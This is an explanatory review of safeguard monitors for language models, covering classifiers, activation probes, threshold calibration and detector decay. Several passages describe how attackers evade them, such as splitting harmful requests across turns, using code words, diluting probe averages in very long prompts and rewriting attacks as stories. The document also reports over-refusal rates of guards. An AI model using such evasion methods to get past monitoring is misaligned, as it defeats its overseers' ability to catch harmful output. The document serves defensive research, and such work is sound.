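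In a bug-bounty programme with about 183 active participants and more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that made Anthropic's first version give detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the guard was nearly unusable because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then added many more harmless categories, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. The new classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

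### Reading the prompt, the response or the activations

A classifier that reads only the prompt can block a request before the model writes anything, and it reads each prompt just once. But it has to infer what the model will do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless text and rely on the model to reassemble them.

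A response classifier checks the model's answer. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, Sharma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 14% with safety training alone, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with a response classifier as well. A response classifier needs more computation than a prompt classifier because chatbots show their answers as they write them, so it has to update its score at every token (a word or part of a word). The system must also stop an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. During the bug bounty, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged.

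Attackers can get past a response classifier by having the model use innocent code words. The answer then looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

Response classifiers can run on very little compute. Jeon and colleagues trained small ones that read only the last question and its answer. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, processed 187 times as many cases per second as LlamaGuard-4, a guard with 12 billion. On two benchmarks left out of training, it missed 42% of harmful responses. A 400-million-parameter version missed 15%, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. The small model did worst when an attacker had split the harmful task across several turns, because its input left out the earlier turns.

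These miss rates are rough. Jeon and colleagues say the test labels describe prompts rather than responses, but their figures imply that only about 5% of cases were labeled harmful, and those benchmarks contain more harmful prompts than that. The training labels were also noisy. They came from a majority vote of seven automated judges, whose agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

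Probes need even less computation, because they read activations the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals, and an update to the model can make the probe less accurate. In Anthropic's tests, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

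Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer raises a particular problem. The label describes the whole exchange, but many harmful answers begin harmlessly. If two answers share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% risk throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the token at position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

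where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The harmless opening has almost no influence, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer is heavily penalised.

### Combining the readouts

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This made code words harder to use but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

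In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works because they make different mistakes. On red-team attacks, the probe's ranking agreed less with the text classifier's ranking than the rankings of two text classifiers agreed with each other.

In the table, a "serious flaw" is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

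| System | Compute (first row = 100) | Serious flaws / red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on the whole exchange | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

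The compute saving is clearly large. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because one flaw in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the oldest system's measured rate of 0.019. The test questions and payments also changed between systems. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a domain, for the third system.

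Anthropic measured the final system's 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic from December 2025, and compares it with the 0.38% from 2025. But in the table, a system with the old design already had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new architecture. The rate also counts every refusal, justified or not.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

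Google DeepMind's probes read only the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 examples, of which just 41 were multi-turn attacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users. To set the threshold, they minimised a weighted average of error rates, weighting false flags on ordinary harmless prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false flags on hard negatives at 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic.

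The shift from short to very long prompts did the most damage. A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the probe's weights. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 1.5, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt with 900,000 tokens, about the length that Kramár and colleagues tested, the average is almost exactly −1 and the attack passes.

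Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request again, but a single high score among 900,000 can then flag a harmless prompt. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design the researchers chose averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and then takes the highest average.

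| Guard | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
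| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts solved the length problem too, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Neither remedy helped much with attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts, which is 14 times Anthropic's overall refusal rate. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because coding requests resemble cyberattacks more than most traffic does.

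Kramár and colleagues recommend pairing the probe with a language model. The probe classifies a prompt on its own when its score is very low or very high, and passes uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash handled about 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe by itself costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

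### Accuracy on public prompts and on new ones

Developers of openly available guards can train them on the same public prompts that others use for testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten such guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

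Harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set (500 of 1,300) but only 7% of the new one (10 of 145). This difference could distort the comparison, so it helps to look at recall on harmful prompts alone.

Young's published accuracies allow a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't explain its drop. Granite-Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. It also wrongly flagged or failed to clear about a third of the harmless prompts overall, so its small drop reflects steady but poor performance.

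Contamination is one possible cause. If Qwen3Guard's training data included the public prompts, its 91.0% partly reflects memorization. But the new prompts differ in style, since the public ones tend to ask for something harmful outright, while many of the new ones present the request as business or research. A guard that had never seen the public prompts could still do worse on the new ones. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. New prompts written in the old style would help separate the two explanations.

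The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote the prompts with particular weaknesses in mind. Some labels are also debatable. For example, a guard could reasonably allow a prompt that asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The 57-point drop is too large to be sampling error, but it measures performance on one author's idea of a difficult prompt. Developers can add new styles of attack after release, as *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes for six new threats to a guard in production.

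### How a guard learns the style of a dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested generalisation on far more data, 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. For each dataset, Fomin trained a probe on the other 17 and tested it on the one left out. Ordinary cross-validation instead splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing.

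With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, cross-validation overstated the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. For example, the harmless examples included emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails classified 99.2% of further Enron emails correctly, compared with 82.6% for a probe that had seen none.

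Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Datasets are easy to recognise, since a classifier identified the source of a prompt with 89.1% accuracy from raw activations and 96.6% from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features.

Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets do not fully explain the drop. Some of the fall in AUROC may be an artefact of pooling, because a different probe scores each left-out dataset and those scores may not share a common scale.

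To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full probe with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means that the feature matters equally whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Of the 50 most influential features for Llama, 14 kept less than half of their weight. Yet removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

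Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. They included reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and training the probe so that its features would not reveal the dataset. Their overall effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets, which raised accuracy on one dataset of attacks by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that the directions that identify a dataset also carry information about harm. This is plausible because an instruction hidden in a tool's output is both typical of certain datasets and the attack itself.

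The probes were still useful on some unfamiliar attacks. They caught 53% of instructions hidden in outside data such as emails, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, while LlamaGuard caught 27% with a false-positive rate of 3.0%. LlamaGuard did better on openly harmful requests, which it is trained to recognise, catching 97% compared with 65% for the probes.

A later paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), reports a partial improvement. Its method adds a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify that message, reads the activations at that point, and then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the model's answer. On datasets held out entirely from training, this raised average AUROC by up to about 4 points, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved the ranking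 about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain was small for Qwen, whose probe already ranked the prompts well.

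## Turning a monitor's score into a probability or an alarm threshold

The runway detector and most language-model guards output a score between 0 and 1. As with the heart-surgery model, these scores can rank cases well without being calibrated, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of failure.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking harmful text above harmless text, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 14 percentage points. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it also ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own guard, but its F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 was 69%, compared with 78% for LLaDA-Guard.

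### Correcting for how rare failures are

LLaDA-Guard turns its score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe text are equally common. A detector trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures has the same assumption built in, so its output will be much too high wherever failures are rare.

Bayes' rule gives the correction, which Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, set out for any number of classes. Let $p$ be the detector's output, $\pi_0$ the share of failures in training and $\pi_1$ the share in use. With two classes, the corrected probability is

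$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi_0}}.$$

Suppose the detector outputs 0.9, half of its training cases were failures, and failures occur once per 1,000 cases in use. Then

$$p' = \frac{0.9 \times 0.002}{0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.1 \times 1.998} \approx 0.9\%.$$

An output of 0.9 on balanced data means odds of 9:1, so it multiplies the odds of failure by nine. If the failure rate in use is 1 in 1,000, that raises the odds from 1:999 to 9:999. The output would have to reach 0.999 for failure to be as likely as not.

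The correction's accuracy depends on how well the detector is calibrated on its own training mix, and small errors near 1 change the result a lot. If only 99% of the balanced cases with an output of 0.999 are failures, the true risk in use is about 9%, not 50%. Sipka and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant, but this can leave a bias towards one class. They report that adding a separate adjustment for each class works better.

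The developer also needs $\pi_1$, which can be estimated without labels from how often the alarm sounds. If $r$ is the share of cases that trigger an alarm,

$$\pi_1 = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With 95% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and an alarm rate of 1.094%, this gives the true failure rate of 0.1%. But if the developer assumes a 1% false-positive rate and it is actually 1.1%, the estimate doubles. If it is actually 0.9%, the estimate is slightly negative. Sipka and colleagues found that impossible estimates are common in practice and propose a method that avoids them, but no method can accurately estimate a rare failure rate when the false-positive rate is poorly known.

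All of this assumes that failures and non-failures each look the same in training and in use, and that only their proportions change. A failure search usually breaks this assumption because it concentrates on certain failures. Suppose 90% of the runway failures found by the search involve a misleading side strip and 10% a centreline lost in the dark, while in use the shares are reversed. If everything else is unchanged, a side-strip image with a corrected probability of 0.9% has a true risk of about 0.1%, while a dark image with the same output has a true risk of about 7.5%. The search also tends to distort the non-failures, since many of them are near misses that rarely occur in ordinary operation.

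### Setting a threshold from failures alone

An operator who only needs an alarm can skip the probability and choose a threshold that limits missed failures. Conformal calibration sets this threshold without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to driver warnings and robot grasping. A simple version for a detector with output $\sigma(x)$ has four steps.

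1. Freeze the detector and collect $n$ failures that played no part in its training.
2. Give each failure a nonconformity score, $v_i = 1 - \sigma(x_i)$, which is high when the detector wrongly considers the case safe.
3. For a target miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Call it $\hat q$.
4. In use, raise the alarm whenever $1 - \sigma(x) \le \hat q$, or equivalently $\sigma(x) \ge 1 - \hat q$.

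With 99 failures and a target of 5%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold comes from the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the alarm sounds when the monitor's output is 0.3 or more.

To prove this, we add one future failure to the 99 and assume that the 100 are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new failure is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95% chance that its score is among the 95 lowest and triggers the alarm.

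A 5% miss-rate target needs a minimum of only 19 calibration failures. With 18, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which doesn't exist, so the monitor has to raise the alarm every time. The runway detector's 0.5% target needs at least 199. Luo and colleagues also prove that a rule relying only on how a new score ranks among $n$ calibration failures can't guarantee a miss rate of $\alpha$ with a false-positive rate below $1 - (n+1)\alpha$. With nine failures and a 5% target, a rule with that guarantee would raise an alarm in at least half of all safe cases.

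### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over future failures and over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so a particular threshold can miss more. If the failures are independent draws and no scores are tied, about one in ten calibration sets of 99 failures will give a threshold that misses more than 8% of future failures.

A developer may want more certainty about the specific threshold it deploys. Luo and colleagues estimate that the number of failures needed for this is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, and their formula gives about 600 for a 5% target miss rate and 95% confidence. That seems too pessimistic, because if the developer sets the threshold at the lowest monitor output among 59 independent failures, the chance that its true miss rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The added certainty requires a lower threshold, which causes more false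 alarms.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a monitor that always raises the alarm satisfies it. It also doesn't apply to each condition separately. If 80% of failures happen by day and the monitor misses 1% of those, it can miss 21% of the failures at night and still miss only 5% overall. Misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter a great deal to a company with a large fleet.

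Developers who care most about false alarms can calibrate on non-failures instead. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for phishing filters with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Each new email gets the value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s(x)$ is its suspicion score and the $s_i$ are the scores of $n$ legitimate emails. If 4 of 999 legitimate emails look at least as suspicious as the new one, the value is 0.005. This is a rank, and it would be a mistake to read it as a 0.5% chance that the email is legitimate. If phishing is rare enough, the email is still probably harmless.

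Conformal calibration worked when the test emails came from the same mixture of sources as the calibration emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the filter, a threshold tuned on validation data gave a false-positive rate of 4.0%, against a target of 1%. Conformal calibration reduced the rate to 0.8% but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. Temperature scaling made no difference, because the model used only 11 distinct scores and rescaling them left the same emails on each side of the threshold.

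### Why mined failures can break the guarantee

Failures found by a search are exchangeable with failures in deployment only if the search samples failures the way deployment produces them. An optimiser that keeps returning to one weakness does not sample them this way.

Suppose 95 of the 99 calibration failures are side-strip failures, which the detector scores at 0.8 or more. The other four involve yellow lines, which it scores at 0.2 or less. The 95th smallest nonconformity score then belongs to a side-strip failure, so the alarm threshold is at least 0.8 and the monitor misses all four yellow-line failures. That is about 4% of the calibration failures, which is within the 5% target. If yellow lines cause 30% of failures at a new airport, the monitor will miss at least 30% of failures there.

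Bista and colleagues bound how much such a shift can raise the false-alarm rate, and the same argument applies to misses. If the calibration and deployment distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, the error rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. In the example, the share of yellow-line failures rises by 26 points, from 4% to 30%, so the bound is 5% + 26% = 31%. The actual error rate can be almost as high as the bound.

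Thresholds can also fail on real data from new sources. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guard that protects AI agents by comparing texts for similarity. Its threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. On legitimate tasks with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a filter on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false-positive rate reached 2.1% in the worst case, against a target of 1%. With Claude, the rate stayed below the target whichever collection was used for calibration, so a change of source doesn't always make a threshold miss its target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which applies conformal methods to the accuracy of language-model answers, reports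 that robustness depends on the scoring model.

The runway researchers say they can't ensure exchangeability across runways. When Chakraborty and colleagues added samples from the test conditions to the calibration data, average recall rose from 99.2% to the intended 99.5%, but accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.3%.

### Reweighting when the input change is known

If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, the calibration failures can be reweighted to match. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight $w(x_i)$, the ratio of how likely its input is in use to how likely it was in calibration. For a new case $x$, the share of each calibration score is

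$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The threshold $\hat q$ is now the smallest score at which the shares, summed from the lowest score up, reach $1-\alpha$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary method. The ratio for all inputs also works when calibrating on failures alone, provided the chance of failure for a given input hasn't changed. The ratio for failures then differs only by a constant factor, which cancels when the weights are converted to shares.

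Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the change.

Weighting leaves less usable data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

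$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the yellow-line example, each yellow-line failure gets a weight of about 7.4 and each side-strip failure about 0.73, so the 99 failures count for about as much as 36 equally weighted ones. For a new image with yellow lines, the 99 failures' shares add up to only 93%, short of the required 95%. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm on every such image, because four yellow-line failures are too few to support a less cautious threshold.

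A condition the search never visited has no examples to reweight. The ratio is also hard to estimate for camera images or long prompts. Each test in a search depends on earlier results, which complicates the weighting further. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weights to data collected with such feedback, but the developer has to know how earlier results influenced the choice of later tests.

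### Moving the threshold after each outcome

When nobody can describe the change in advance, the monitor can adjust its threshold as labelled outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method, which adjusts the target error rate $\alpha_t$ used at time $t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, analyse a version that moves the threshold directly. To control false alarms with an alarm that sounds when the score exceeds $\tau_t$, the rule is

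$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the $t$-th non-failure set off the alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target and a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet non-failure lowers it by 0.005. The threshold stays level when one non-failure in ten causes a false alarm. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, use this rule in a robot monitor.

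For scores between 0 and $B$, and a starting threshold in the same range, the false-alarm rate after $T$ non-failures satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{B + \eta}{\eta T}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $21/T$, or about 0.02 after 1,000 non-failures. The bound needs no assumption about the data. When the threshold is above 1, no score can set off the alarm, so the threshold can only fall. When it is below 0, it can only rise. Its net change is therefore at most 1.05. That change equals 0.05 times the surplus or shortage of false alarms, so the number of false alarms stays within 21 of its target.

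After 100 outcomes, the same bound is 0.21, which is too loose to be much use for a 10% target. A mirror-image rule can control missed failures, but it counts only failures, so if they occur once per 1,000 cases, collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million cases. A guard can also leave the rule without outcomes it needs, because if the fallback takes over and nothing goes wrong, nobody knows whether the alarm was false.

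The bound applies to the long-run average, so a quiet month can offset one with many false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a constant step size, even on perfectly stable data, the threshold keeps returning to both extremes, where the error rate is 0% or 100%. Shrinking the steps over time lets the threshold settle, but it then reacts slowly to a sudden change unless someone enlarges the steps again. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method that adapts to changes of unknown size.

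### Why a threshold cannot repair bad ranking

Setting a threshold doesn't change the order of a monitor's scores. Moving the threshold trades missed failures against false alarms, and the order determines how many false alarms come with a given miss rate. Suppose the scores of failures and non-failures follow normal distributions with the same spread. When the threshold is set to miss only 5% of failures, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 has a false-positive rate of 5%. The rate is 43% with an AUROC of 0.9 and 95% with an AUROC of 0.5. An adaptive rule would find the right threshold in each case, but the last monitor would still be useless because it flags failures and non-failures at the same rate.

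Separate thresholds for different conditions can help because they change how cases from one condition compare with cases from another. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studies guards on the tool calls of language-model agents. A fixed threshold for each role in a call kept errors within the allowed limit in 19 of 24 test conditions, compared with 14 for a single fixed threshold. However, separate thresholds don't change the order of the scores within each role.

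Improving the ranking requires a better score. Bista and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each email with some randomness in its answers. With one rating per email and a conformal threshold, the filter caught 28.5% of the unwanted emails. Averaging three ratings per email raised this to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

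## How monitors decay when inputs and users change

A monitor can get worse even if nobody changes it or the system it watches. Its training data and threshold come from past inputs, and new inputs can differ because the environment drifts, ordinary users change their habits, or people look for inputs that the monitor misses.

### Drift, new habits and deliberate attacks

Environmental drift, such as an ageing camera or fresh paint on a runway, can cause both types of error. If ordinary images start to resemble past failures, the monitor raises more false alarms, and if failures start to look ordinary, it misses more of them. The drift doesn't depend on what the monitor does, so an operator can measure its effect by labelling a recent random sample.

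Changes in ordinary use mostly affect false alarms, because nearly all traffic is harmless. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a jailbreak detector calibrated on curated instructions may have a very different false-positive rate on real chatbot traffic.

Attackers mostly increase the number of missed failures. Suppose a guard misses 2% of attack wordings. Someone who tries 50 unrelated wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, and can then reuse that wording or post it online. If most attackers adopt it, the guard would miss nearly every attack people send, while still catching 98% of the old wordings. This violates the random-sampling assumption behind a conformal threshold, because attackers choose their next inputs based on what the guard let through.

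Malware detectors show a similar imbalance. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) found in *ADAPT* that drift in two collections of Android apps affected malicious apps more than harmless ones. Over time, the detectors' confidence fell for malicious apps but stayed fairly high for harmless ones.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of decay on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests are real chats from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten a day from 76 texts, favouring those whose votes were highest or rising fastest. They took most of the other jailbreaks from online forums and checked them by hand. They paired almost every jailbreak with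 its own harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, and averaged about 4%. In another version, the detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and they retrained it on all the data so far, treating its labels as correct. That version missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, the same as a detector retrained every week on true labels.

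The data probably make self-labelling look easier than it would be against determined attackers. The 3,000 samples come from only 76 texts, so each text appears about 39 times on average, and a detector that catches a new text a few times can learn to catch the remaining copies. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't adapt to it. They cover only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and work with any harmful request. The data are from 2023, when models and attacks were quite different.

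### Why a detector can learn from its own labels

Suppose a detector scores each prompt and flags everything above 5. Harmless prompts score 0 to 2, and attacks score 8 to 10. Attack scores then fall to between 6 and 8. The detector still labels every attack correctly, and retraining on its labels moves the threshold to 4, midway between the two groups. When attack scores fall again, to between 4.5 and 6.5, the retrained detector catches every attack, while the original would miss those below 5. But if attack scores had fallen straight to between 2.5 and 4.5, the original detector would have labelled every attack harmless, and retraining on those labels would have reinforced the error.

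Kumar, Ma and Liang proved a version of this argument in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) and tested it on American school portraits. A classifier trained to tell male from female pupils in photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photos from those years, but 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training in chronological steps through the intervening years raised it to 84%.

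Their proof requires each example to move only a short distance between steps. A new type of input that slowly becomes more common doesn't meet this condition, because the new examples are far from the old ones from the start. Gradual self-training didn't help with this kind of change in the experiments. A completely new jailbreak technique would therefore be a sudden change for the detector even if it took months to spread. The 2023 results suggest that new jailbreaks mostly resembled earlier ones.

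Errors can also build up over rounds of self-training. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the detector's loss, which counts mistakes and near-mistakes, doubles every two rounds. At that rate, a loss of 1% could reach 50% within 14 rounds. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much tighter limit on the error under weaker assumptions.

Self-labelling did worse when Piet and colleagues gave the detector less to start from. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

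| Set-up | No retraining | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of true labels, then weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of true labels, then weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of true labels, then retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month of true labels, but only the final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

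In the last three rows, self-labelling was slightly worse than no retraining. That difference could be due to chance, since these are single runs and the unretrained detector's recall varied by about two points between repeats in the main experiment. The gap between self-labelling and true labels is larger, at 2.3 to 4.3 points.

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, learned from its own labels and at first seemed to work well. Alam and colleagues recount that when a later study tested it with a more realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, its performance collapsed as it trained on its own mistakes, which they call "self-poisoning".

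The same could happen to a jailbreak detector, because jailbreaks make up about 17% of the 2023 dataset and are probably far rarer in real traffic. If a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate labels the dataset, about 0.5% of the prompts it flags as jailbreaks are harmless. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the flagged prompts would be harmless, and the next version of the detector would be trained on those labels.

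### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

Piet and colleagues built a second detector, called active monitoring, for attacks unlike any in the training data. It relies on a prompt's effect on a language model rather than the prompt's wording.

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer, and only prompts that drew a harmful answer go on to the next step.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. It does this correctly 95% of the time.
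3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the text as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm helps exclude prompts that are harmful for other reasons. For example, a long violent story may draw a violent answer no matter which request the system inserts, so it produces only one type of harm.

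Active monitoring caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The self-labelling detector did better on the ordinary data but much worse on two automated attacks absent from the dataset. Of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% and the self-labelling detector 10%. For GCG, which appends a computed string of characters, the figures were 79% and 14%. The misses came mostly from step 2, because the language model struggled to separate the parts of a prompt when it contained nonsense.

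This method finds an attack only after the model has answered it, and each check requires ten more answers. That makes it more useful for alerting analysts to a new technique than for blocking prompts. An analyst who confirms the technique can add examples to the faster detector's training data.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The security company Sangfor put a guard into use on 30 March 2026. By June, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, its staff had identified 15 new types of threat that the guard needed to learn. One type was requests that facilitate gambling, and the original guard missed 57% of the harmful prompts in it. Another was attacks written as role-play, where the guard missed under 3% of the harmful prompts but flagged 67% of the harmless ones. So a new style of attack can also cause false alarms if harmless users write in the same style. Sangfor selected these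 threats because the guard handled them badly, so the figures show how large individual gaps can become but not how fast the guard decayed overall.

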